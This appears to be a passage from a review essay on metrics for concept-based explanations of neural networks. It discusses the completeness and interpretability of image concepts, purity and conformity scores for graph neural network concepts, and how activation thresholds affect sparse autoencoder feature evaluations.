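Yeh and colleagues' method also had the highest completeness, so concepts can be both complete and interpretable. But besides completeness, its training objective rewards concepts that lie close to their nearest patches and far from one another. The researchers added these terms to make the concepts interpretable.

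Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* and found that the two goals can favour different methods. They decomposed the last feature maps of image classifiers in three ways and measured how well the reconstructions reproduced the models' outputs. Principal components did best and clustering worst. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which can add concepts together but not subtract them, came close to principal components, though the gap grew with the number of concepts. Zhang and colleagues still recommend it, partly because it did better in their experiments with people.

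### Would a simple head solve the problem?

The proof relies on a head that can undo any recoding. One reply is to allow only a simple head, such as a linear rule or a shallow decision tree. Unintelligible concepts would then score badly because the head could not undo the recoding.

The reply works in some cases. Suppose the model must decide whether an animal is striped, and the answer is yes for zebras and tigers. A linear head can use the original concept "striped" directly, but it fails with the recoded concepts because the answer is yes only when exactly one of them is present, which is XOR.

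For the zebra model, though, a linear head rules out none of the 24 recodings. If the four pairs of values are the corners of a square, "zebra" is always one corner, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other three. The rule is that striped plus hoofed exceeds 1.5 with the original concepts, and that hoofed minus the new concept exceeds 0.5 with the recoded ones. A decision tree can also pick out any corner with two questions. With three concepts, a linear head or a decision tree can still handle all 40,320 recodings if the model outputs yes for just one combination, although the tree then needs three questions.

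When concept values are continuous, a linear head allows even more sets of concepts to predict equally well. Any reversible linear mixture of the concepts, such as a rotation, works because the head can adjust its weights to compensate. This also holds for SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's measure, whose head has no trainable parameters. If the explanation supplies the adjusted weights as importances, every weighted sum stays the same.

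The completeness score of Vielhaben and colleagues is just as insensitive to such mixtures, because it depends only on the space that the concepts span together. In the earlier example with the weights (2, 1, 2), two concepts along the first two axes have a completeness of about 0.56. Rotating both concepts by 45 degrees within their plane makes each a mixture of the first two activations, but the score does not change because the third axis is still the remainder.

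Rotated concepts are less likely to score as complete with a decision tree, because each split tests only one concept and a slanted boundary takes many splits. But a concept that already contains the answer scores well with either a tree or a linear rule.

Debot and Marra (2025) discuss such a case in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They study networks that predict from concepts named by people together with a "sidechannel" of extra, unnamed numbers. In their example, the sidechannel is a single neuron that encodes the class label, and a linear layer puts all its weight on that neuron. Anyone can see that the layer makes its prediction by copying the neuron's value, but the value itself remains unexplained.

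Debot and Marra therefore separate two properties. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow the step from concepts to prediction, and representation interpretability if the prediction uses only quantities that the person understands. The model with the copying neuron has only functional interpretability. They show that a related completeness score, based on mutual information, can also reach its maximum here if the named concepts contain everything the neuron encodes.

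Debot and Marra's experiments suggest that a simple head can even push a model towards concepts that nobody understands. In one task, the network sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum, and the named concepts are the digits themselves. The digits determine the sum, but a linear rule that decides separately whether the sum is, say, 7 cannot do so from indicators of which digits are present, for much the same reason that it cannot compute XOR. Models with simple heads were therefore either faithful to the digits and very inaccurate, or accurate and wholly dependent on the sidechannel, whose unnamed numbers encoded what the head could not compute from the digits. One model avoided this trade-off when it was given logical rules taken from a decision tree.

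They also trained a linear model to predict whether a face looks young. Many of its largest weights were on unnamed neurons. When they penalised reliance on these neurons, the large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. So the original model could have used concepts that people understand with almost no loss of accuracy, but nothing in its training encouraged this.

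A head receives the value of each concept as a number and only has to combine the numbers. A person must first work out what each number stands for, and a short formula does not help with that. How simple a concept is for a head to use also depends on the model's function. If a model classified tigers and horses as positive and zebras and lions as negative, a linear head could reproduce this perfectly from the concept "striped or hoofed but not both", but not from "striped" and "hoofed".

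### Is the model or the concept set at fault?

Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts has very high completeness but makes no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on things that are hard to explain. The completeness score would then measure how much of what the network has learned is beyond human understanding.

This is possible, but the recoding argument offers another explanation. If a network had separate neurons for stripes and hooves, a discovery method could still return "hoofed" and "striped or hoofed but not both" and get a perfect score. The puzzling second concept would be the method's fault, but the score would be the same if the network really used that concept.

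*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example of how examining neurons one at a time can mislead. In a toy network with two inputs, no single hidden neuron corresponds to either input, which suggests that the network does not represent them separately. That conclusion comes entirely from an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because after a change of coordinates the first hidden dimension equals the first input and the second dimension equals the second input.

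The readable version is not necessarily the true one either. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a method that favours interpretable concepts when explaining a finished network can make the network "appear more interpretable than it actually is". "Striped" and "hoofed" explain every output of the zebra model, but the layer under study might still represent the stranger concept. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output, which a completeness score does not involve.

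Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, provide some evidence that models differ in how intelligible their features are. They trained sparse autoencoders of the same type on six image models and took the features that mattered most for predictions on a fixed set of 559 images. Participants saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a model trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a model of similar size trained on unlabelled images.

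Part of this gap probably comes from the models, since the discovery method was the same. But one method gives only one of many possible recodings for each model, and a different recoding might make DINOv2's features easier to understand. Colin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between interpretability and accuracy in classifying images. With only six models, however, their test could easily miss a real correlation, and the measured correlation between accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48.

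### A complete explanation that people could not understand

The contributions of the concepts that MCD finds add up exactly to the model's output, but Vielhaben and colleagues did not measure whether people understand those concepts. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues considered MCD's explanations hard to understand and built a variant, HU-MCD, to fix this (*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, CVPR 2025).

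MCD clusters the activations at every position of a coarse grid, so the regions it highlights are blocky and often cut across objects. HU-MCD first divides each picture with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-annotated masks to outline objects and their parts. It then runs each segment through the classifier, passing a mask through the layers along with the picture so that the classifier largely ignores what lies outside the segment. This replaces ACE's grey padding, which can distort the activations. The remaining steps follow MCD.

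Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD, MCD and ACE on ten ImageNet classes in a study with 41 participants recruited online. Each participant did 15 trials, five for each method. In each trial, participants saw a test image with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten exemplars. They chose the concept the region belonged to, and could select up to three concepts or none. They also marked which of the five concepts they could recognise and described each of those in one or two words.

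| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the correct concept | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable and described uniquely | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

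With 205 trials per method, the first row corresponds to 144, 88 and 64 correct matches. Choosing a concept at random would be right 20 per cent of the time, so participants using MCD did only moderately better than chance. They did better with ACE, which has no completeness guarantee.

Participants marked half of MCD's concepts as recognisable, but the concepts within a class looked alike. People described two different MCD concepts in almost as similar terms as they described the same one (0.38 against 0.41). One would expect this if the subspaces together contain the right information but divide it in ways that people do not.

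However, the study cannot separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of how they were displayed. HU-MCD's exemplars have clean outlines, while MCD's have blurred blocks that might make even a sensible concept hard to match. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded participants who matched fewer than 20 per cent of the regions correctly, so the percentages may be somewhat too high for people in general. Matching a region to similar pictures also requires less understanding than stating what the concept responds to.

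They tested faithfulness separately on 500 validation images. In the deletion test, they removed the regions of each concept from an image, starting with the most important concept, and recorded how fast the classifier's accuracy fell. In the insertion test, they started from a fully masked image and restored the regions in the same order. If the importances are right, accuracy should change sharply at the start of each test. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in both tests, although its lead over MCD narrowed during the insertion test. ACE was close to random on insertion.

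So the concepts became more intelligible without becoming less faithful by these measures. The tests may favour HU-MCD somewhat, because they measure accuracy against the share of pixels removed, and precise outlines include fewer surrounding pixels.

Using human-made outlines could also make a network look more interpretable than it is. Vielhaben and colleagues had already objected that ACE's segments come from a separate algorithm and may not correspond to anything the classifier uses. The same objection applies to HU-MCD, although that method clusters the segments by the classifier's activations and keeps a remainder for whatever the concepts miss.

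The outlines also limit the kinds of concept the method can find. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), HU-MCD tends to return whole objects, large parts and backgrounds, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. Stripes are a texture, so for the zebra model it might well return the legs and the grass but miss the stripes, one of the two properties the prediction depends on.

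## Purity and conformity as measures of noise in a concept

The person who has to name a concept needs its exemplars to look alike, but a completeness score does not depend on whether they do. If she sees four house-shaped graphs and a tangle of random edges, she cannot tell whether the tangle belongs to the concept or is there by accident. For graphs, researchers have measured this noise with purity, the number of changes it takes to turn one exemplar into another, and conformity, the share of exemplars whose type occurs often in the concept.

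### Purity

Magister and colleagues introduced purity together with GCExplainer. They call a concept pure if its exemplars are identical, and they measure any departure from this by the graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one graph into another:

GED(g₁, g₂) = min [ c(e₁) + c(e₂) + … + c(eₖ) ]

The minimum is over all sequences of edits e₁, …, eₖ that turn g₁ into g₂, and c is the cost of an edit. In the simplest version, adding or deleting a node or an edge costs 1.

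Suppose a concept has three exemplars. The first is a plain house, which has four nodes in a square, a fifth node as the roof, and six edges. The second is the same house with one node of the base graph attached, which is two edits away from the first (adding a node and an edge). The third is the house with an extra diagonal across the square, which is one edit away. The average distance from the plain house to the other two is 1.5.

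A purity of 0 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. The score is not adjusted for the size of the graphs, so two edits count the same whether they barely change a graph of 15 nodes or remove one of the two oxygens from a nitro group.

Users of GCExplainer choose the number of clusters and the number of steps around a node that each drawing covers. Magister and colleagues varied both settings for BA-Shapes, the test graph with 80 houses. Completeness depends only on the number of clusters.

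| Clusters | Completeness (target: true label) | Purity, one step | Purity, two steps | Purity, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

The best purity, a perfect 0.000, occurs with 15 clusters and three steps. Magister and colleagues instead chose ten clusters and two steps, which has the fourth-best purity of the nine settings. They preferred ten clusters because completeness is highest there, and two steps because the drawings then show the whole house with little else around it. They also describe two steps as the favourable setting whatever the number of clusters, but with 15 clusters, three steps gives better purity.

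On the Reddit threads with 20 clusters, purity was 2.056 at one step, 9.000 at two and 6.000 at three, where lower is better. One step had the best score by far, but its drawings contained only very simple structures, and the concepts seemed redundant. Magister and colleagues favoured two steps, despite its having the worst purity, because the drawings made it clearer which concepts stood for users reacting to a topic and which for experts answering questions. They conclude that completeness and purity can guide a user but are "insufficient to pick a suitable k and n", the numbers of clusters and steps.

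Purity scores tend to be better for small drawings because they have fewer ways to differ. At a radius of zero, every exemplar would be a single node, so every concept would be perfectly pure if node labels were ignored.

### The graphs that purity leaves out

Exact edit distances take so long to compute that Magister and colleagues compared only the three exemplars nearest to each cluster's centre, and only if they had at most 15 nodes. They considered 15 nodes enough because the shapes they expected to find are smaller.

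Both restrictions probably make concepts look purer than they are. The exemplars nearest to the centre are likely to be the most alike. The neighbourhoods that exceed the size limit often reach into the random base graph, where hardly any two places look the same. Magister and colleagues mention the alternative of comparing the nearest exemplars with the farthest, which would show more of the variation within a cluster.

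Some concepts seem to have been left out of the average purity score of 3.375. Each concept's purity is an average of at most three whole numbers, so ten concepts cannot produce that average, although eight can. In a comparison of alternative designs on BA-Grid, many settings have no purity score because the exemplars were too large. This happened in 18 of 20 settings that used hierarchical clustering instead of k-means.

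The perfect score in the table may therefore rest on very few concepts. Three steps from a node in a house often lead well into the densely connected base graph, so most neighbourhoods of that radius presumably have more than 15 nodes. Because their averages cover different numbers of samples, Magister and colleagues gave completeness more weight when comparing designs.

Average purity across their seven datasets ranged from 0.000 on BA-Grid to 6.968 on Mutagenicity, where individual concepts scored from 0 to 14.5. They attribute the high scores on artificial data to concepts made of base-graph nodes, and those on real data to less regular structure and perhaps poorly chosen settings.

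Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, used the same measure to compare GCExplainer with a network that forms its concepts during training. The new network's purity was close to 0 on the artificial graphs and slightly worse than GCExplainer's on the molecules and the Reddit threads. Finding the largest subgraph that all the exemplars share could remove irrelevant nodes from the neighbourhoods, but Magister and colleagues judged that this would take an extremely large amount of computation even for small graphs.

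### Conformity

HELP avoids the fixed radius because it merges connected nodes of the same cluster, and the merged nodes are the exemplar. Jürß and colleagues sort these exemplars into types of isomorphic subgraphs and count how many there are of each. If a concept c has N exemplars, of which nⱼ belong to type j, then

conformity(c) = (1/N) × Σ nⱼ , summed over the types with nⱼ ≥ t × N

The noise threshold t is 10 per cent in their experiments. Suppose a concept has 200 exemplars: 120 nitro groups, 50 nitro groups with a carbon atom attached, and three rarer types with 18, 7 and 5 exemplars. A type needs at least 10 per cent of the exemplars, or 20, to pass. The two common types together have 170, so conformity is 170/200, or 85 per cent, and the other 30 exemplars count as noise.

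At the first merging step, the node labels that must match are atom types. At later steps, where a node may stand for a group of atoms, the label is the number of that group's concept.

A layer's score is the unweighted average over its concepts, excluding empty ones, which have a conformity of 100 per cent by definition. Large and small concepts therefore count equally. For example, if one concept has 9,900 exemplars and a conformity of 95 per cent, and another has 100 exemplars and a conformity of 15 per cent, the layer scores 55 per cent, even though about 94 per cent of all the exemplars pass the threshold in their own concept.

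### Reasons for preferring conformity

Jürß and colleagues object that the number of edits is a poor guide to whether a difference matters. A single edit can turn one functional group into another with a very different effect. For example, replacing the nitrogen in a nitro group with carbon gives the carbon and two oxygens of a carboxyl group. Two neighbourhoods may also be many edits apart only because irrelevant atoms surround the functional group they share.

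They also want the measure to account for atom types, which GCExplainer ignores in practice. This objection applies to how Magister and colleagues used the edit distance rather than to the distance itself, which could also count a changed label as an edit.

Jürß and colleagues also object to purity's assumption that a concept should contain only one type of subgraph. They give the example of carbon chains, whose exact length may hardly affect the property that the network predicts. Grouping chains of three, four and five atoms into one concept then makes sense and leaves fewer concepts to interpret. This concept counts as noisy under purity because each extra atom adds two edits, but its conformity is 100 per cent as long as each length makes up at least a tenth of the exemplars.

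This seems to be the best of their reasons, because it concerns what a concept should be. But conformity doesn't account for near misses. An exemplar with one stray atom belongs to a different type, just as a completely unrelated shape would, and whether it counts as noise depends only on how often its type occurs.

### Completeness and conformity together

Jürß and colleagues say that the two scores should only be viewed together. They compared HELP with GCExplainer and with DiffPool, a method that reduces every graph to a fixed number of new nodes. For DiffPool, an old node's concept is the new node to which it is most strongly assigned. The table gives averages over three trained models, in per cent. For HELP and DiffPool, the concepts come from the first merging step. The target for completeness is the true label.

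| Dataset | HELP: completeness | HELP: conformity | GCExplainer: completeness | GCExplainer: conformity | DiffPool: completeness | DiffPool: conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested shapes | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 16.8 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| One or two circles | 52.3 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 74.4 | 53.5 | 0.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 73.7 | 83.6 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 53.6 | 42.9 |
| BBBP | 80.8 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 5.8 | 77.1 | 0.0 |
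| REDDIT-BINARY | infeasible | 96.2 | infeasible | infeasible | infeasible | 93.0 |

On the artificial dataset of nested shapes, HELP's and GCExplainer's concepts both predict the label perfectly, so they have the same completeness, but their conformity differs sharply. In an average GCExplainer concept, 83.2 per cent of the exemplars belong to types too rare to pass the threshold, compared with 0.2 per cent for HELP.

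On the molecules, GCExplainer's concepts are more complete than HELP's, by 5.2 points on BBBP and 3.8 on Mutagenicity, but far less conforming. GCExplainer's conformity also varied a good deal between the three models, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points on BBBP and 10.1 on Mutagenicity, though the gap to HELP is many times larger. The circles are an exception, because HELP merges whole circles of many different sizes, and every one of them counts as noise in the conformity score.

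GCExplainer's concepts come from the last layer of its network, while the table shows HELP's after only the first of its two merging steps. Jürß and colleagues partly attribute GCExplainer's higher completeness to this difference. They expect HELP's later layers to combine the early concepts into more meaningful ones. On the circles, completeness rose from 52.3 to 100.0 per cent after the second step, but on the molecules both completeness and conformity fell. On BBBP, completeness fell from 80.8 to 78.3 per cent and conformity from 84.8 to 57.5. On Mutagenicity, completeness fell from 73.7 to 70.8 and conformity from 83.6 to 63.5. Jürß and colleagues argue that completeness doesn't measure everything the later concepts contribute, because groups of atoms may help the following layers without predicting the label by themselves. HELP's lead in conformity on BBBP still shrinks from 79.0 points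 to 51.7 when the last concepts of each method are compared.

### How much depends on what is displayed

HELP displays only the merged nodes, whereas GCExplainer displays everything within a certain radius. Low conformity for GCExplainer could therefore mean that its clusters are noisy, or only that it displays too much.

Jürß and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they scored HELP's own concepts a second time using the whole neighbourhood as the exemplar instead of the merged nodes.

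| Dataset | HELP, merged nodes only | HELP, whole neighbourhoods | GCExplainer, whole neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested shapes | 99.8% | 97.3% | 16.8% |
| Mutagenicity | 83.6% | 47.5% | 16.5% |
| BBBP | 84.8% | 33.2% | 5.8% |

On BBBP, changing the display lowers conformity by 51.6 points with the same network and clusters, which is about two thirds of the gap between HELP and GCExplainer. On Mutagenicity, the change of display accounts for just over half of the gap. By contrast, two variants of HELP that form or train the clusters differently had a conformity of 84.4 and 84.0 per cent on BBBP, less than a point below the standard version.

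The way concepts are displayed may also explain part of the remaining gap. HELP takes its first concepts after two layers, so a node's activations depend on nodes up to two steps away, and the neighbourhoods reach equally far. GCExplainer takes its concepts from the end of a network that has the same layers, at least five in total, but no merging. If its neighbourhoods also reach as far as the layers do, they are much larger, and large neighbourhoods are rarely isomorphic. Results from HELP's second merging step fit this explanation. Each node has by then taken in information from further away, and conformity with whole neighbourhoods is only 7.5 per cent on BBBP, close to GCExplainer's 5.8 per cent.

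Radius could also matter for the nested shapes, which look like a counterexample because HELP loses only 2.5 points there when it switches to neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood of two steps seldom extends far beyond one small shape, while one of five or more steps includes several shapes in many combinations. One would have to score GCExplainer's clusters at a radius of two steps to find out how noisy they are.

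Jürß and colleagues reasonably see the display as part of the method, since it determines what a person takes the concept to be. However, cutting an exemplar down to the merged nodes can hide information that the network used. In their example, two concepts each consist of a pair of nodes, one forming the bottom of a house and the other the bottom of a triangle. The merged nodes look identical, so a person can only distinguish the concepts by seeing the surroundings.

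A neighbourhood with as many hops as the network has layers contains everything that can affect the node's activations. Two such neighbourhoods therefore produce the same activations if they are isomorphic and have the same labels. GCExplainer loses this guarantee in practice when it ignores node labels and lets the user choose a smaller radius. Jürß and colleagues argue that the guarantee is of little use anyway if it leaves a person with too many types to look through. Their solution is to count the merged nodes but draw a few neighbourhoods around each type, which they found generally sufficient.

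### The cost of comparing graphs

Sorting exemplars into types requires many isomorphism tests, and no known polynomial-time algorithm works for all graphs. Jürß and colleagues avoid most of these tests by using Weisfeiler–Lehman hashes. Each node starts with its label. In every round, its new label is computed from its current label and those of its neighbours. After a few rounds, the algorithm condenses the collection of all labels into one short code. Isomorphic graphs always have the same code, so two exemplars with different codes need no further comparison.

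Different graphs can also share a code. For example, two six-atom carbon rings that share a bond have the same code as two five-atom rings joined by a bond. Both have ten atoms and eleven bonds, and their labels change in the same way in every round. Matching codes therefore still require an exact test.

Even with this shortcut, Jürß and colleagues could compute HELP's conformity on REDDIT-BINARY for only half of the test set. Using whole neighbourhoods was infeasible for both HELP and GCExplainer, so we cannot tell how much of HELP's 96.2 per cent depends on the display. Edit distances take even more computation, since they require a search for the fewest edits that turn one graph into another, and the two graphs may differ anywhere.

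### Later graph papers

The computation that purity requires also led other researchers to change it or drop it. In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), Azzolin, Longa and colleagues use another method to find the parts of each graph that matter most for its prediction, then cluster these parts. They redefine purity as the share of a cluster's members that carry its most common label. The best score is now 1 instead of 0, and a cluster of 90 houses and 10 grids scores 0.9. The labels are the shapes known to matter in the dataset, with "Others" for everything else.

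This version is easy to compute but depends on the list of labels. On Mutagenicity, average purity was a perfect 1.00 with two clusters, one of nitro groups and one of "Others". The second cluster could contain any mixture of fragments and still count as pure. On artificial graphs with houses, grids and wheels, purity rose from 0.42 with two clusters to 0.91 with eight, as expected when different shapes no longer have to share a cluster. On a dataset of contacts between hospital staff and patients, however, purity was highest with four clusters, at 0.80, and fell to 0.70 with eight.

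One cluster in the artificial graphs contained parts with at least two of the shapes, a combination found in only one of the two classes. This supports the view of Jürß and colleagues that a concept can properly contain several types of subgraph.

In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) left purity out because their concepts were too large for edit distances. They propose scores that don't require comparing graphs. One measures how consistently nodes of the same node-level concept go to the same cluster, and others measure how strongly nodes belong to their clusters. These scores describe how decisive the clustering is, but a cluster's exemplars can still differ when the scores are high. On a dataset where the network must recognise grids and houses, the strength of assignment averaged over clusters was 0.91 out of 1, yet in one of their examples a grid and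 a house ended up in the same cluster. They suggest there may have been too few clusters.

They cite HELP but do not use conformity. Magister and Liò (2026) do not use it in *Concept Graph Convolutions* either. They report accuracy and completeness, and judge by eye whether the concepts are coherent. However, they adapt completeness to whole graphs as HELP does, by using concept counts.

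## Choosing the noise threshold, and what it misjudges

A type of exemplar counts towards conformity only if its share of the concept's exemplars reaches the noise threshold t. Suppose a concept has 100 exemplars, divided into four types of 60, 25, 9 and 6. At t = 5 per cent, all four types count and conformity is 100 per cent. At 10 per cent, only the two largest count and conformity is 85 per cent. At 30 per cent, only the largest counts and conformity is 60 per cent.

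A small change in the exemplars can have a similar effect. If one exemplar moves from the last type to the third, the counts become 60, 25, 10 and 5. The third type then passes at t = 10 per cent, and conformity rises from 85 to 95 per cent. The jump is larger when several types lie near the threshold. Ten equally common types each have exactly 10 per cent of the exemplars, so conformity is 100 per cent, but with eleven such types each share falls to about 9.1 per cent and conformity drops to 0.

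Whether a borderline type passes is partly luck. A type that makes up 10 per cent of a concept in the long run will reach the threshold in only about 55 per cent of random samples of 100 exemplars.

### Scores at a single threshold

Jürß and colleagues call the need to choose t an "obvious drawback" of their definition, but they report scores only for t = 10 per cent. Their additional experiments vary the clustering, the gradient calculation and the display, but not t. The scores do vary little between training runs. After HELP's first merging step, the standard deviation over three models was 0.3 points on Mutagenicity and 1.4 on BBBP, so the jumps seem to average out over many concepts.

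A different t could still change which of two concepts looks better. A concept with eight equally common types has a conformity of 100 per cent at t = 10 per cent and 0 at t = 20 per cent. The concept with 60, 25, 9 and 6 exemplars scores 85 per cent at both.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison of methods. GCExplainer's conformity on BBBP is 5.8 per cent. At t = 1 per cent, this score would rise steeply if the exemplars fall into a few dozen types with 2 or 3 per cent each, but would hardly change if almost every exemplar is unique. A person could learn the concept in the first case by studying a few dozen drawings, but probably not in the second. Jürß and colleagues publish bar charts of how many exemplars of each type a concept has, from which readers can estimate the score at other thresholds.

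### Varied and rare exemplars that count as noise

HELP's conformity of 0 per cent on the graphs with one or two circles is a false alarm, since the model solves that task perfectly by putting all nodes into one concept. Every node in a circle has two neighbours that look just like it, so message passing gives all nodes the same activations.

The score is so low because circles of different lengths count as separate types. The graphs have an even number of nodes between 6 and 40. If all graph sizes are equally common and circles in the same graph have the same length, no length makes up more than about 6 per cent of the exemplars.

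GCExplainer scores 74.4 per cent on the same data, although the network it explains does no better than always guessing the more common class. This is probably because of how the exemplars are drawn. Each drawing shows only the nodes within a fixed number of steps of a given node, and in a large circle these form a chain. With a radius of six steps, for example, every circle of at least 14 nodes produces the same chain of 13. If all circle sizes are equally common, about 74 per cent of the nodes lie in such circles, and their exemplars would look alike only because the drawings leave out part of each circle.

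The circles also weaken the best argument for preferring conformity to purity, which is that one concept can properly contain carbon chains of several lengths. At most 1/t types can pass a threshold of t, so no more than ten can pass the usual threshold of 0.1. A concept containing twelve equally common chain lengths would therefore have a conformity of 0, even if chain length made no difference to the prediction.

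Much of what counts as noise in the molecule datasets may differ only slightly from the more common types. To make their charts for Mutagenicity and BBBP more readable, Jürß and colleagues merge each type with at most 500 nodes into the next larger type that it contains, provided that type has at least two nodes. They justify this by observing that small types are generally close variants of larger ones, such as the same functional group with an extra carbon atom. The charts therefore group together some exemplars that the score counts as different.

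A rare type can also decide the prediction. Suppose a concept has 1,000 exemplars, 950 harmless carbon chains and 50 nitro groups. The nitro groups make up 5 per cent, so they count as noise, and conformity is at least 95 per cent if the chains have only a few common lengths. But HELP passes the average activations of the merged nodes to the next layer, not just the number of their concept. Later layers can therefore distinguish the nitro groups from the chains and may classify a molecule as mutagenic because of them. A viewer who ignores the noise would miss the reason for the prediction.

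Whether the nitro groups count as noise also depends on what else is in the concept. The same 50 groups would pass in a concept with 400 exemplars, where they make up 12.5 per cent.

### Concepts that pass too easily

DiffPool's concepts on Mutagenicity have a conformity of 100 per cent after the second pooling step, but their completeness is only 53.6 per cent, little better than chance. DiffPool's first step turns every molecule into a fully connected graph with the same number of nodes, so the exemplars of the second step must match. Jürß and colleagues say that such concepts may be easy to understand but are not meaningful, because everything counts as the same concept.

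On BBBP, DiffPool's conformity rises from 0 per cent after the first step to 100 per cent after the second, while its completeness stays at 77.1 per cent. HELP's second step has a completeness of 78.3 per cent and a conformity of 57.5 per cent. Looking at both scores together does not help much here, because DiffPool appears almost as complete as HELP and far less noisy. The comparison leaves out the baseline of 79.4 per cent for the atom types alone, which is higher than both completeness scores.

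A concept can also pass if it mixes unrelated things. If half of its exemplars are nitro groups and half are carbon chains of one length, both types pass easily and conformity is 100 per cent. Ten unrelated types in equal numbers would also give 100 per cent. Such a mixture is not always a fault. In the dataset of nested shapes, Jürß and colleagues found a concept that contained both the centre of a house and part of a pentagon. Completeness was 100 per cent, so they infer that either the two have the same effect or the other concepts present distinguish them. Conformity would be equally high if the clustering had gone wrong.

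A concept with ten exemplars or fewer always has a conformity of 100 per cent, even if no two exemplars are alike, because each one makes up at least 10 per cent of the concept and so meets the threshold. A few such concepts can noticeably raise the average conformity for a layer.

### Thresholds in other methods

Other concept methods need cut-offs too, and some researchers have tested theirs. Yeh and colleagues varied β, their threshold for concept values, from 0 to 0.3 on their synthetic images. Completeness stayed above 0.93, as did a score for how well the concepts matched the five relevant shapes. The choice of β probably matters less than the choice of t because β removes only weak values, and the head can adapt to the change in training. Conformity has no training step that could adapt in this way, and a type that narrowly fails loses all its exemplars at once.

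Researchers using sparse autoencoders must decide how strong an activation has to be before a feature counts as active. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts protein structure and set the cut-off at 60 per cent of a feature's maximum activation. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of another protein model, tried five cut-offs between 0 and 80 per cent and kept whichever made a feature best match a known biological concept. Choosing the cut-off this way favours every feature, but the study then checked the strongest matches on separate proteins.

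Cutting off weak activations can hide how ambiguous a feature is. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a language-model feature whose stronger activations occur in the documentation of Python code, while the weaker ones occur in all sorts of text. They tried to remove such ambiguity by training autoencoders whose features are either fully on or off. The average feature became easier to interpret, but some features made no sense and were active on a large share of all text, in one case on more than half of the tokens (words or parts of words). When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, the ordinary autoencoders did slightly better. They suspect that the uninterpretable information had moved from the weak activations into these very common features.

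Other thresholds discard whole concepts. After clustering, ACE keeps a cluster if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the 50 photographs.
- They come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more than 50 of them.
- There are more than 100 of them.

Ghorbani and colleagues presumably count each cluster's segments before trimming it to 40, because otherwise no cluster could meet the last two conditions. The rules would remove irrelevant scenery, but they would also remove a pattern that decides the prediction for only a few photographs.

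Researchers often filter sparse autoencoder features by frequency as well. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) counts features as "almost dead" if they are active on fewer than one token in 100,000. A feature for an uncommon surname could fall below this threshold and still have a clear meaning. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image features, removes dead, almost dead and very frequent features before the evaluation and randomly samples the rest, so its results apply only to features that pass the filter.

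*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that features that are active very often reflect something in the model itself, although they have a reputation for being accidents of training. The researchers studied features that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens in the language model Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no features of this kind. Some of the frequent features track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others favour words with a certain initial. One is active on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A similar feature for S, with 95 of its top 100 tokens beginning with that letter, is active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens, so a 10 per cent threshold separates two features that do much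 the same thing.

Jedryszek and Crook found that a filter for reproducibility can fail in a similar way. They kept only features that recurred when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. With this filter, it took less effort to find features that a language model could recognise from examples. But the filter also discarded five features that matched existing biological annotations, four for zinc-binding sites and one for a short motif in certain enzymes. The motif occurs only 23 times among the 196,175 amino acids in their data, and the feature detected nine of these. A feature can be rare and meaningful without mattering to the model's output, and they have not tested whether the protein model uses any of the five.

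The threshold in *Subgraph Concept Networks* has a clearer rationale than most. Magister and colleagues measure how strongly nodes belong to each of K clusters and count a node in a cluster only if its probability of belonging there is at least 1/K. A node divided evenly between all clusters would have this probability, so a lower one doesn't indicate membership. The 10 per cent threshold in conformity has no comparable justification.

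### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The simplest remedy is to plot conformity against t. This has not been suggested before for conformity, but it has precedents elsewhere. Jedryszek and Crook varied their reproducibility cut-off, normally 0.5, from 0.35 to 0.70. The proportion of the selected features that passed their test ranged from 35 to 64 per cent, and 0.5 was not the best value. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, divided each feature's activations into ten bands by strength instead of choosing a cut-off. They then tried to identify which of five texts did not activate the feature. They were right 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent in the strongest bands, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

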